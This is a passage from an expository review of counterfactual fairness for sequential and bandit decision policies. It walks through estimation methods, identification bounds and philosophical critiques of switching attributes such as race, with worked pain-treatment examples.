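A natural fix is to compare each person only with people who had the same previous state and got the same action. The person in the example was in state 0.2 and got action 1. From there, people with Z = 0 move to −0.6 on average and people with Z = 1 move to 0.66. The gap is 1.26, so her counterfactual second state is −0.4 + 1.26 = 0.86.

This is the same as switching Z in the latest equation while keeping her actual earlier state: 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.86. But with Z = 1, her first state would have been 1.2, not 0.2. That difference of 1.0 carries forward with a weight of 0.8, which accounts for the whole error of 0.8. People with Z = 1 who start at 0.2 are poor stand-ins for her because they are unusually low for their group, with a first noise value of −0.5, while she is unusually high for hers, with a value of 0.5.

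| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.58 |
| Counterfactual state, by comparing groups at each step (FLAP) | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.57 |
| Counterfactual state, by switching only the latest step | 1.20 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Correct counterfactual state | 1.20 | 1.66 | 1.13 |

All the methods agree at the first step because there are no earlier steps to account for. After that, their errors about the past are large enough to reverse verdicts. A rule that takes action 1 when the state is at least 1 treats this person unfairly at steps 2 and 3, but an auditor who switches only the latest step will pass it both times. If the threshold is 1.3 instead, the rule treats her fairly at step 3, but an auditor who uses FLAP will fail it.

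Switching the sensitive attribute only at the latest step would be correct if the attribute had no effect before then. Otherwise, the auditor has to recompute every state in order from the first, as the sequential estimators do.

### Bandits: repeated decisions about new people

Some systems make repeated decisions, each about a new person. An online shop, for example, recommends an item to one customer, observes whether she buys it, and moves on to the next. The shop learns from earlier customers, but what it shows one customer doesn't change the next one's features. Researchers who study bandit algorithms usually assume a setting like this.

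*Achieving Counterfactual Fairness for Causal Bandit* (Huang, Zhang and Wu, 2022) puts the fairness constraint on rewards. A policy is fair to a customer if her expected reward would change by no more than a set tolerance had her sensitive attribute been different. In each round, the algorithm estimates this change for every candidate policy, adds a margin for uncertainty, and discards any policy for which the total exceeds the tolerance. In 5,000 simulated rounds of an email advertising campaign with a tolerance of 0.1, the algorithm made no unfair decisions, while three algorithms without the constraint each made between 3,030 and 3,473.

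A policy can give equal action probabilities without giving equal expected rewards, and vice versa. Suppose live calls help a patient less if she isn't a native English speaker. A policy could give her the same chance of a live call whatever her ethnicity and still violate the reward constraint. A policy that made her chance of a live call depend on her ethnicity could satisfy the constraint, but it would fail the per-step test. Huang and colleagues can determine the change in reward exactly only when the sensitive attribute affects none of the customer's other features. Otherwise, as in the pain example, their method gives a lower and an upper bound.

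Chen, Tian and Quinn (2025), in *Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness Constraints*, study a version in which the algorithm has to learn as it goes which actions are fair, so it makes some unfair choices early on. They give guarantees that both the reward lost and the total unfairness grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average of each per round shrinks towards zero.

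Huh, Bae and Lee (2026) show in *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* that such guarantees need a further condition. The data include only the reward a customer actually produces, not the one she would have produced with another attribute value. They construct two possible worlds that generate identical data under every policy but have different best fair actions. Since no policy can distinguish the worlds, however much data it collects, every policy has losses that grow in proportion to the number of rounds in at least one of them.

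The missing condition is that the observed data must be informative about everything the counterfactual rewards depend on. A follow-up by Chen, Tian and Quinn (2026), *A Causal Decomposition Approach for Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, adds a strong form of this condition, which requires the data on each action to be informative enough on its own. Huh and colleagues require this only of the data on all actions together. Under this weaker condition, losses grow as the number of rounds to the power of two-thirds, so 1,000 times as many rounds lead to 100 times the loss. Huh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

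None of these methods accounts for a patient who returns the next week. The bandit methods treat each person's features as a fresh draw, so they would treat a patient's pain in week 5 as a new person's, unrelated to her earlier pain or calls. Comparing expected rewards in the current round also misses delayed effects. Two types of call might reduce this week's opioid risk equally but leave a patient in different amounts of pain a month later. PowerED's bandit also ignored delayed effects.

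### Feedback in lending, and looking one step ahead

Before anyone applied counterfactual fairness to policies, researchers had found that fairness criteria for single decisions can backfire when the decisions change people's circumstances. In the best-known study, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that a lender can satisfy a group criterion such as demographic parity and still lower the disadvantaged group's credit scores, as Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024) recount in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*.

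Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying will lose 10 points on average if she gets the loan. A lender that must approve equal shares of both groups may have to lend to many such applicants in the poorer group, and their average score will fall.

Wang and colleagues cite this study and two from 2020. Creager and colleagues used causal graphs to model fairness in systems that change over time, and D'Amour and colleagues used simulations to study fairness over the long term.

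Zuo and colleagues argue that counterfactual fairness has the same weakness. Suppose an applicant can afford a loan but could not have afforded it if she had belonged to another group. A counterfactually fair lender gives her the same chance of a loan in both cases. If she gets the loan in both, she repays it in the actual case and defaults in the counterfactual one, so her credit scores diverge.

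*Lookahead counterfactual fairness* requires a person's outcome after the decision to have the same distribution in the actual and counterfactual worlds. In the simplest example, the outcome is Y = U₁ + U₂ + Z, where Z is −1 or 1. A predictor that uses only U₁ + U₂ is counterfactually fair. People respond to it by working to improve their predictions, which raises U₁ and U₂ by 1 each. Their outcomes rise by 2 in both worlds, so the original gap of 2 remains.

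A theorem in the paper extends this to any counterfactually fair predictor, provided that people's responses depend only on their noise and the prediction. The theorem is slightly too broad as stated, because the gap closes if the outcome is U multiplied by Z and everyone's response brings U to zero. But the reasoning holds whenever the attribute adds a fixed amount to the outcome, because the same person with the same prediction responds the same way in both worlds, and the attribute then adds the same difference as before.

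The paper's simulation with 1,000 people supports this. After people had responded, the average gap between their actual and counterfactual outcomes was 1.296 under a counterfactually fair predictor, the same as under a predictor with no fairness constraint. Zuo and colleagues' predictor reduced the gap to zero. It was also much more accurate than the counterfactually fair predictor (a mean squared error of 0.064 against 0.520) and slightly less accurate than the unconstrained one (0.036). These results depend on a linear causal model and on knowing how strongly people respond to predictions. For non-linear models, the paper mostly guarantees only that the gap shrinks.

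Their predictor closes the gap by making effort bring a larger benefit in whichever world the person starts out worse off. This requires giving her different predictions in the two worlds, so in general the predictor violates counterfactual fairness. It also accounts for effects only one decision ahead, while a patient's first call in PowerED could affect the next 11. Zuo and colleagues identify a 2022 paper by Hu and Zhang as the closest earlier work on longer sequences. Its method keeps the decisions themselves fair throughout repeated interactions, counting only the attribute's effects along causal paths the analyst considers unfair.

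## What switching an attribute means and which of its effects should count

The per-step test relies on switching Z, which stands for an attribute such as ethnicity or sex. The switch is easy to compute, but some scholars deny that anyone can even imagine changing such an attribute while the person stays the same. Even if the switch makes sense, it removes every effect of the attribute on a patient's states, including effects that a good doctor would want to respond to.

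### Why race and sex may not be separable causes

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is not the sort of thing that can vary alone. Like most social scientists, she thinks racial categories came out of slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation, not biology. A person's race is then a position in a social system, and it affects what the person's other traits mean to everyone else. On this view, two people can't match in every way except race, unless "race" means only its outward signs, such as skin colour or a name. Nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop, either, but she regards this as a practical difficulty that researchers can get around, for example by sending employers matching job applications under different names.

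Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal graphs. These graphs assume *modularity*, which means that someone could in principle alter one causal relation and leave all the others unchanged. This assumption fails if one variable is part of what another is. Belief in papal infallibility is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so being Catholic doesn't cause the belief the way a thrown rock causes a window to break. A graph with an arrow between "Catholic" and "attends Sunday Mass" implies that if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects.

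Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think sex works the same way. Their main case is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants got in but only 35% of female applicants did. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal analyst might ask how women would have fared if they had applied to each department as often as men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of maths with men is part of what sex means in our society. Sex would mean something different in a world without that association, so it is unclear why the treatment of women in that world would show whether Berkeley discriminated.

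They use earlobes to explain why the social meaning matters. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection isn't wrong in the special way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. It would be if people with attached earlobes also faced pressure to stay out of maths. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that detecting discrimination requires an account of what the category is and a moral theory of how to treat people in it, neither of which a causal test provides.

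Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race could support switching a person's race. Some philosophers say that races don't exist, which leaves nothing to switch. If race is a social construction, its meaning depends on a history of injustice and arguably can't vary separately from it. Kasirzadeh and Smart consider the remaining option, that race is a biological trait, scientifically outdated. They also argue that choosing a counterfactual world involves value judgements, since the facts alone don't determine which features of a person should stay the same. They list ten kinds of question for designers to answer first, such as what the designers take race to be and what they lose by turning it into a variable.

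These arguments are strongest against tests that change race and hold everything else constant. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a blog post, criticises Pearl for describing employment discrimination in this way. The arguments apply less strongly to the per-step test, because reported pain changes along with Z. The recomputed score can still be the same even if a way of talking about pain is part of belonging to an ethnic group rather than an effect of it. The difficulty is with what the test does hold fixed, especially the noise. U may include a patient's upbringing and her past experience of doctors, and some of that may be part of her ethnicity. If so, it is unclear what "the same noise with a different ethnicity" would mean.

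### Perceptions, signals, bundles and abstractions

One reply is to switch what the decision-maker believes about a person's race, not the race itself. Greiner and Rubin proposed this in 2011, according to Weinberger's *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe it as the predominant view in causal inference. It fits the best-known experiment on hiring, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kusner and colleagues also mention race perception as something an experimenter could change. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that this only moves the problem, because we still have to say what people are perceiving.

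Weinberger objects more specifically that race may affect hiring not only through the employer's reaction to it, but also through earlier discrimination that denied the applicant qualifications. The employer's perception of race can't explain that earlier effect, which happened before the employer had heard of her. This seriously limits the per-step test. PowerED's algorithm had no information about ethnicity, so an auditor would have no perception to switch. If the auditor changed only the ethnicity recorded in a database, every policy that didn't use that entry would pass, including one whose actions depended on under-reported pain.

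Weinberger himself proposes that such experiments change a *signal* of race. Changing a name on a résumé is informative only because employers treat names as evidence of race, and whether something counts as such a signal is partly a social and moral question. This account explains the résumé experiment well without requiring a theory of what race is. But it applies mainly to decision-makers who detect race, and Weinberger sets aside harder cases such as decisions based on indirect proxies. A pain score that happens to differ between groups is closer to a proxy than to a signal.

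Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a bundle of components that researchers can change separately. For pain reports, an experimenter could change the language of the monitoring calls and see whether the scores change. The experiment is clear, but this approach replaces the single switch of Z with many switches that have different results.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) treats race as a summary of more detailed features, so that it can still be switched as a single variable. The paper compares race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red things will peck at both crimson and scarlet ones. Nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade, but redness still causes the pecking because every shade of red has the same effect. Similarly, switching a person's race means changing enough of the features that make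 it up, such as appearance, ancestry and social position, to change the summary. Race and its components go in separate models at different levels of detail, so no single model has to treat them as independent causes. The analyst must list the features that make up the category, and critics can then dispute the list.

The approach works fully only if every way of making the switch has the same effect, a condition called *causal consistency*. Suppose a patient from outside the group that understates pain reports 6. Under the equation from the first section, S = 6 − 2Z + U, she would have reported 4 as a member. But suppose half the members grew up speaking Spanish at home and understate their pain by 3 points, while the other half understate it by 1. She would then have reported either 3 or 5, and her record doesn't show which. If the rule assigns a live call at 5 or more, she would have got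 a recording at 3 and a counsellor at 5.

Mossé and colleagues mention a looser version, in which the average effect only has to be close to almost all the individual effects. This requirement is useful for the per-step test because researchers can partly check it by estimating the equations separately for different parts of a group. The test's result then indicates whether a rule responds to Z, given a stated account of what Z is and how it affects people.

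*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids assuming modularity by using *backtracking* counterfactuals, which leave all the equations intact and trace a different value of the attribute back to different background conditions. If some of those conditions also affect pain, they can't be held fixed as the noise is in the per-step test, so this would be a different test.

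### Under-reported pain and real pain

Even when people agree on what switching an attribute means, someone has to decide which of the switch's effects are unfair. The per-step test allows none of them. Suppose two clinics both assign a live call when reported pain is 6 or higher.

The first clinic uses the earlier pain example, S = 6 − 2Z + U. Real pain is 6 + U in both ethnic groups, but the group with Z = 1 understates its pain by 2.

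At the second, everyone reports pain accurately, and Z is education. Patients who left school early (Z = 0) tend to do heavy manual work and have 2 points more pain than the others. Reported pain is again S = 6 − 2Z + U.

| | First clinic: under-reporting | Second clinic: more real pain |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Z = 1, U = 0 | Z = 0, U = 0 |
| Real pain | 6 | 6 |
| Report and call | 4, recording | 6, counsellor |
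| Report and call with Z switched | 6, counsellor | 4, recording |
| Real pain with Z switched | 6 | 4 |

The equation is the same at both clinics, so the rule fails the test at both for the same reason. At the first clinic, the failure exposes a real mistake, because the rule denied the patient a counsellor on account of her ethnicity when she needed one as much as anyone else in equal pain. At the second, the rule fails because it gave a counsellor to someone whose work had put her in more pain.

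A rule that assigns a live call whenever U is at least 0 would pass at both clinics. At the first, it gives counsellors to exactly the patients whose real pain is 6 or more. At the second, a patient who left school early and has pain of 5.5 gets a recording, while a better-educated patient with pain of 4 gets a counsellor. The rule ignores the extra pain that goes with leaving school early, so it treats each patient the same whatever her education.

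Whether it is desirable to remove all of an attribute's effects depends a lot on what the state measures. If a high score earns a benefit, as with exam results or creditworthiness, removing them usually helps the group that has been held back. If a high score indicates need, removing them takes help away from the group that is worse off. Medicine has many cases of the second kind. Kasirzadeh and Smart note that medical researchers sometimes use race or gender deliberately, as in work on prostate cancer screening. A policy that offered this screening only to men would fail a test for sex, but a sensible clinic would keep it.

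The test can also miss an unfair rule when two effects cancel. Suppose a group has 2 points more real pain and understates its pain by 2 points. Its reports are then the same as everyone else's, and a rule that uses only those reports passes. But a member whose real pain is 8 reports 6 and gets the help that others get when their real pain is 6. The review that Wang and colleagues cite suggests a similar combination among Hispanic Americans.

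We can't tell from pain reports alone which clinic we are in. We also need another measure of pain, such as a physical examination or a record of what the patient can do, and it must not have the same bias.

### Removing only the unfair effects

A *path-specific* approach, such as the variant Kusner and colleagues describe, removes only the effects someone has judged unfair. For the group whose two effects cancel, it would remove the under-reporting and keep the extra pain, so a patient who reports 6 would get the treatment appropriate for 8.

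In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) developed such a method for decisions made in several stages. Their example is a hotline for reports of child abuse, whose staff must decide whether to send a caseworker to a family. Race might directly influence this decision, which would be unacceptable. It might also be associated with family circumstances that predict abuse, which staff may have good reason to consider. Such variables, which carry an effect from one variable to another, are called *mediators*. Nabi and colleagues also treat any effect of race on whether a child is taken from its family as unacceptable, whether or not the effect passes through the hotline's decision.

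With Z for race, M for the mediators and A for the decision, the direct effect of race on the decision is

E[A(z, M(z′))] − E[A(z′)],

where E is an average over all families. The first term is the rate of visits if every family had race z but had the circumstances it would have had with race z′. The second is the rate if every family simply had race z′. Since the circumstances are the same in both terms, any difference comes from the direct route. Nabi and colleagues require such differences to be zero, or within a small tolerance, for each decision and for the final outcome. These are averages, so, unlike the per-step test, they allow favours to some families to offset unfair treatment of others.

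To find a good policy, they first construct a "fair world", the probability distribution that is closest to the recorded data among those without the forbidden effects. They adjust only the models of the attribute and the mediators to construct it. They prove that the forbidden effects then remain absent in this world whatever decision rules the policymaker chooses, so the search for a good policy needs no further restriction.

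New cases still come from the real world, so the policy can't use a new family's actual race or mediators. It has to average over possible values or draw replacements from the adjusted models. This is awkward because the analyst may have approved the route through a parent's history of drug treatment, yet the policy can't use that parent's own history. Nabi and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information and leave a general solution to future work.

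"Counterfactual Fairness of Sequential Policies" tests its method on simulated data for 5,000 people, each facing two decisions. Without fairness constraints, the learned policy had an expected outcome of 7.22 or 7.62, depending on the learning method, where higher is better. The constraints lowered these to 6.10 and 6.27, a loss of 15% to 18%, but both were still well above the 4.82 that the original decisions produced.

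Nabi and colleagues' real data came from criminal justice and involved a single decision for each of 5,278 Black and white defendants. Each defendant had a score from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used when deciding whether to hold people before trial. Nabi and colleagues treated a score of 7 or more out of 10 as a decision to jail the defendant. They allowed race to affect decisions through prior convictions and blocked its direct effects. The data contained no measure of how good a decision was, so they invented one, with an adjustable penalty for releasing someone who goes on to reoffend. For most penalties, the fair policy produced a smaller racial gap in jailing than the unrestricted policy, but didn't eliminate the gap.

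Part of the remaining gap arises because the route through prior convictions is allowed, and Nabi and colleagues point out that blocking it too would narrow the gap further. People may want to leave the route open if they think convictions mostly reflect behaviour, but not if they think convictions largely reflect where police patrol. Running the algorithm can't settle this disagreement, and Nabi and colleagues leave such choices to policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the general public.

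Whoever decides whether to count an effect of race that passes through a family's history of drug treatment would need to know whether that history predicts abuse equally well in each racial group, and whether the records are equally complete. They would also need a believable causal graph. Even with this evidence, they would still have to judge whether it is right to give a family more scrutiny for circumstances that past injustice may have produced.

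For PowerED, this kind of approach would need a separate measure of pain, which the data lack. Real pain and reporting style both affect the pain score, but only the score is recorded, so the graph has one arrow where two are needed to make the judgement. An analyst could therefore only assume how much of the gap between groups comes from real pain and how much from reporting style.

Path-specific methods are also open to the conceptual objection because, as Phenomenal World (2019) points out, they still switch race at the top of a causal diagram and follow its effects downwards. If anything, they require more of the analyst, who has to imagine a patient who belongs to one ethnic group when she feels pain and another when she reports it. If ethnicity can't be split in this way, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument applies in full.

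### Restrictions on the attribute

Wang and colleagues' framework requires the sensitive attribute, Z, to be fixed over time and to have a limited number of categories. They present it for one attribute at a time, and their causal graph has no arrows into Z. Some attributes meet these conditions better than others.

Switching an attribute is simpler if the attribute stays fixed over time. Sex recorded at enrolment will rarely change during a 12-week trial, but disability or marital status might, and education might over a longer period. Mossé and colleagues point out that even a person's racial classification can change with location. If an attribute with two values can change every week, a patient has 4,096 possible attribute histories over 12 weeks instead of two, and the auditor has to decide which to compare. Switching is harder still if the actions affect the attribute. If live calls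 help some patients recover from a disability, disability in week 8 is partly a result of earlier calls, so the auditor can't switch it freely while holding those calls fixed.

Wang and colleagues examined four attributes in the PowERED data, including age, which analysts have to divide into bands to use in this framework. Suppose pain rises by 0.05 points per year of age, and patients average 35 years old in the younger band and 65 in the older one. Average pain then differs by 1.5 points between the bands, so moving a 51-year-old into the younger band lowers her pain by 1.5 points, as if she had become 21. The model also counts age-related differences within a band as noise, so a policy could treat 51-year-olds and 80-year-olds differently because of age-related pain and still pass.

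Considering sensitive attributes one at a time can hide unfairness. Suppose women report less pain than men, by 3 points among Hispanic patients and by 0.5 among everyone else. If 20% of each sex is Hispanic, the overall gap is 1 point. A model that includes sex but not ethnicity will estimate that a Hispanic woman who reports 4 would have reported 5 as a man, when the right answer is 7. A rule that assigns counsellors at pain scores of 6 or more will then wrongly pass the fairness test in her case.

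Wang and colleagues say that their method extends easily to several attributes, and mathematically it does, since each combination of values can serve as one value of Z. The obstacle is having enough data for each combination. Four attributes with two values each make 16 groups, so PowERED's 207 patients would average about 13 per group, and some groups would have hardly anyone in them.

**No shared causes.** Education is again a difficult case, because childhood poverty can both shorten a person's schooling and lead to more pain in adulthood. Suppose people who left school early report 2 points more pain, with 1.5 points due to poverty and 0.5 due to the lack of schooling. A patient in this group who reports 6 would have reported 5.5 with more schooling, but a model that ignores poverty predicts 4. A rule that assigns a live call at 5 or more treats her fairly, since she would get the call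 either way, but it fails the test because the model predicts that she wouldn't get one with more schooling.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) discusses attributes that have causes of their own. Marital status, for example, depends on gender because there are more widows than widowers. The standard procedure is to delete the arrows into the attribute before switching it. This defines the counterfactual, but estimating it still requires data on the shared causes. Nabi and colleagues' model lets background factors affect the sensitive attribute and adjusts for them, but the graph Wang and colleagues use has no such factors.

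How people enter a study can cause a similar error even when the attribute and pain share no causes. PowERED enrolled only people who had come to an emergency department with pain. If members of one group go to hospital only when their pain is severe, those who enrol will have unusually high noise for their group, and the gap between groups in the data will differ from the true effect of the attribute. Weinberger raises a related problem about hiring, where an applicant who had lived her whole life as a person of another race would probably never have applied for the same job. A PowERED patient with a different ethnicity might never have misused opioids or gone to that hospital, but the model has no equation for enrolment, so she is in the trial in both worlds.

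## Estimating counterfactual states and building fair policies on them

Applying the per-step test, or learning a policy that passes it, requires working out what states a person would have been in with another attribute value. The auditor in the three-step example could compute these states because they knew the equations. An analyst usually has only records of what happened, and different equations can fit the same records, as the two pain models in the first section showed. A simpler example shows how much the resulting verdicts can differ.

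Suppose a state S is 0 or 1, and the noise U is a fair coin flip, also 0 or 1. In the *plain model*, S = U for everyone. In the *flipped model*, S = U for people whose sensitive attribute Z is 0, and S = 1 − U for people with Z = 1. Under both models, half of each group has S = 1, so the two produce identical data. Now take a rule that acts when S = 1. Under the plain model, switching Z never changes S, so the rule is fair. Under the flipped model, switching Z always changes S, so every decision would be reversed. A model in which some share of people follow the flipped equation and the rest follow the plain one would also fit the data. The data are therefore consistent with any proportion of unfair decisions, from none to all.

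### How much the data can establish

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, determined when this problem arises for a single decision. Even a known causal graph and unlimited data don't determine the counterfactual probability if the known facts about the person include something that the attribute affects and the decision depends on. The per-step test conditions on the person's whole history, including her states, so it has the same problem whenever the attribute affects the states and the policy responds to them.

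If the analyst leaves S out of the known facts, the question can be answered, but it becomes whether people with Z = 1 would get the action more often, on average, if they had Z = 0. They would not under either coin model, since the rate is one half for both values of Z.

When the probability has no unique value, Wu, Zhang and Wu give bounds. If the rule uses only S and the analyst knows the person's S, her counterfactual chance of an action lies between the lowest and highest chances the rule gives at any state. Suppose the rule acts 60% of the time at S = 1 and 20% of the time at S = 0. A person at S = 1 then has a counterfactual chance between 20% and 60%, so switching her attribute lowers her chance by between 0 and 40 percentage points. The rule is certainly fair to her if the auditor tolerates differences of up to 50 points, but an auditor who tolerates only 10 can't tell from the data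 whether it is fair.

Wu, Zhang and Wu use these bounds to adjust an existing classifier until it is certain to stay within the tolerance. But with a tolerance of zero, the lowest and highest chances have to be equal, so the rule can't respond to the state at all. An exactly fair policy that responds to pain therefore needs assumptions that go beyond the data.

Researchers have since extended such bounds. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents an algorithm that can bound any measure of counterfactual fairness when the data are categorical. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, bound counterfactuals in sequential problems. They vary the action rather than the sensitive attribute, but the difficulty is the same. The analyst knows which state a person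 moved to from one state and wants to know where she would have moved from a different state under the same noise.

Let p be the probability of the next state that occurred, and q the probability of some next state from the other situation. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of the second state lies between (p + q − 1)/p and q/p, cut off at 0 and 1. For the coins, p and q are both 0.5, so the range is 0 to 1. If both were 0.9, the range would be 0.89 to 1, so the bounds are useful when the next state is nearly predictable.

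Because bounds of this kind are often useless, and widen further over several steps, Lally and colleagues add two assumptions:

- **Stability:** the outcome changes only if some other outcome has become more likely relative to the one that occurred.
- **Monotonicity:** observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual world, and can't make the other possible outcomes more likely.

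Either assumption rules out the flipped coin. Both are reasonable if S = 1 means the same thing in both groups, but the coin data can't confirm them.

Even with both assumptions, not knowing the causal model leaves some uncertainty that more data can't remove. In a simulated navigation task, Lally and colleagues bounded the total reward that a better policy would have earned on 100 recorded runs. When they learned the transition probabilities from 10,000 runs, the lower and upper bounds averaged 183 and 398. With a million runs they averaged 241 and 389, and with the exact probabilities they were still 249 and 387.

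Many researchers avoid the gap by choosing one causal model, usually the standard Gumbel-max model, but the resulting policies can perform very badly if a different model is correct. In a game called Frozen Lake, Lally and colleagues compared policies derived from the Gumbel-max model with policies derived from their own bounds, using each policy's worst-case value across all the causal models that fit. The Gumbel-max policies averaged −4.8, while the policies derived from the bounds averaged 34.6.

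The two methods developed for the per-step test also give a single counterfactual state for each person at each step, because each relies on a strong enough assumption about the noise.

### The sequential residual method

Wang and colleagues assume that the noise is *additive*. Each state equals an amount that depends on the attribute, the previous state and the previous action, plus U, and the same goes for each reward. A person's noise is then whatever remains after subtracting the predicted state from the actual one. Statisticians call this remainder a *residual*. The method has five steps:

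1. Fit a model μ(s, a, z) that predicts the average next state and the reward from the current state, action and attribute. Wang and colleagues fit a small neural network for each attribute value, using all patients and weeks together.
2. Calculate each group's average first state and its share of the population.
3. Estimate a person's first counterfactual state from these group averages, as FLAP does.
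4. At each later step, subtract the prediction for her actual previous state, action and attribute from her actual state. Then add this residual to the prediction for the other attribute value, using the same action but starting from her previous counterfactual state.
5. Estimate her counterfactual rewards in the same way.

Step 4 as a formula, with hats for estimates, is

ŝₜ(z′) = sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + μ(ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′).

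Applied to the person in the three-step example, with a perfectly fitted model, it gives:

| Step | Actual state | Prediction with Z = 0 | Residual | Prediction with Z = 1 | Counterfactual state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| 3 | −0.58 | −0.98 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

These values are correct. The prediction of 1.46 at step 2 is 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.2, where 1.2 is her counterfactual first state. Using her actual first state would repeat the mistake of switching the attribute only in the latest step.

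Wu, Zhang and Wu had already criticised additive noise as too simple a model of how data are produced. Like the first version of FLAP, the residual method gives wrong results if the same noise has a larger effect in one group than in the other.

### The sequential quantile method

Zhang and colleagues carry over a person's rank instead of her residual. Their method has the same sequential structure, but it estimates the whole distribution of the next state, not just the average:

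1. For each attribute value, previous state and action, estimate the *quantiles* of the next state, such as the value that 75% of people fall at or below.
2. Find the person's rank among people with her attribute value, previous state and action.
3. Take the state at the same rank in the distribution for the other attribute value, with the same action and her previous counterfactual state.

The formula is ŝₜ(z′) = Q(τ, z′, ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁), where τ is her rank and Q gives the state at that rank. If the state has several components, such as pain intensity and pain interference, the method treats each separately. It handles rewards the same way.

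Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with noise that is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so 0.5 is at the 75th percentile. Suppose a patient in the group has a predicted pain score of 4 and would have a predicted score of 6 outside it. Scores then run from 3 to 5 inside the group and from 5 to 7 outside. With noise of 0.5, she reports 4.5, the 75th percentile of her own distribution. The 75th percentile of the other distribution is 6.5, and the residual method also gives 6.5.

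The methods disagree if noise affects scores twice as much outside the group as inside it. Scores there run from 4 to 8, and the 75th percentile is 7, which is correct because 6 + 2 × 0.5 = 7. The residual method still gives 6.5.

As noted earlier, Zhang and colleagues assume that each state component strictly increases with a single noise number. This condition, called *strict monotonicity*, is what lets ranks carry over, and the proof is short. Let u be the person's noise value and f the equation for her next state. Her rank is the probability that someone with the same attribute, previous state and action ends up in a state no higher than hers:

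P(f(z, s, a, U) ≤ f(z, s, a, u)) = P(U ≤ u).

The two sides are equal because f increases with the noise, so a state is no higher than hers exactly when its noise is no higher than hers. The right-hand side doesn't contain z, s or a, so her rank is the same with any attribute value, even though a different value would also have changed her previous state.

Whether monotonicity is plausible depends on what the noise represents. Zhang and colleagues think it is reasonable if the state is reported pain and the noise is the pain the patient feels, since more pain should lead to higher reports in every group. It is less plausible if the noise has opposite effects in different groups. For example, a relative's presence might lead patients in one group to report more pain and patients in another to report less.

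The toy model from the first section, in which noise enters with a minus sign for one group, is an extreme case. For the patient who reports 5, both methods return a counterfactual report of 7, but the correct answer under that model is 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an analyst could test monotonicity with existing statistical methods, but only after deciding what the noise represents and finding a way to estimate it.

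The requirement of a single noise number can also fail on its own. An exam score may depend on room temperature, illness and stress, and Zhang and colleagues argue that one number for the student's overall comfort may summarise all three. This works only if the factors combine in the same way in every group. Suppose illness and stress each lower scores by one point per unit in one group, but stress lowers them by three in the other. A student in the first group who is one point below average because of illness would also be one point below in the other group, but one who is one point below because of stress would be three points below. Both students have the same rank in the first group, so the quantile method can't tell them apart.

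### Assumptions and cost

| | Sequential residual method | Sequential quantile method |
|---|---|---|
| What carries over to the other world | Difference from the prediction | Rank in the predicted distribution |
| Assumption about the noise | Adds the same amount whatever the attribute, state and action | Pushes the state in the same direction whatever the attribute, state and action |
| Can the spread differ between groups? | No | Yes |
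| What the analyst has to estimate | Averages | A grid of quantiles |
| Several state components | Usually one model for all | Usually separate models for each |

Zhang and colleagues prove that additive noise always satisfies strict monotonicity, but not the reverse. They describe the residual method as a shortcut for the quantile method that works when the noise is additive.

The wider method needs more computation and works less well on small datasets. With a grid of 99 percentiles, running a separate regression for each percentile would take 297 regressions for PowerED's two pain scores and reward, not counting those for the first week. Some neural networks can fit the whole grid at once. Standard quantile regression can also return values outside the possible range, and separately fitted curves can cross, so that the estimated 80th percentile falls below the 75th.

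Extreme ranks are the hardest to estimate. The 10 Hispanic patients in PowerED's learning arm provide at most 110 week-to-week transitions. Only five or six of these would lie above the 95th percentile, and they would be spread over different pain scores and types of call. The residual method is limited to the same transitions, but it estimates an average, which uses all of them.

### Whole-number scores

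Rounding pain scores to whole numbers leaves a patient's noise uncertain, as shown earlier, and so gives her a range of ranks instead of one. Suppose next week's reports have these distributions, given a patient's previous state in each world and the same call:

| Pain score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside the group | 0% | 0% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |

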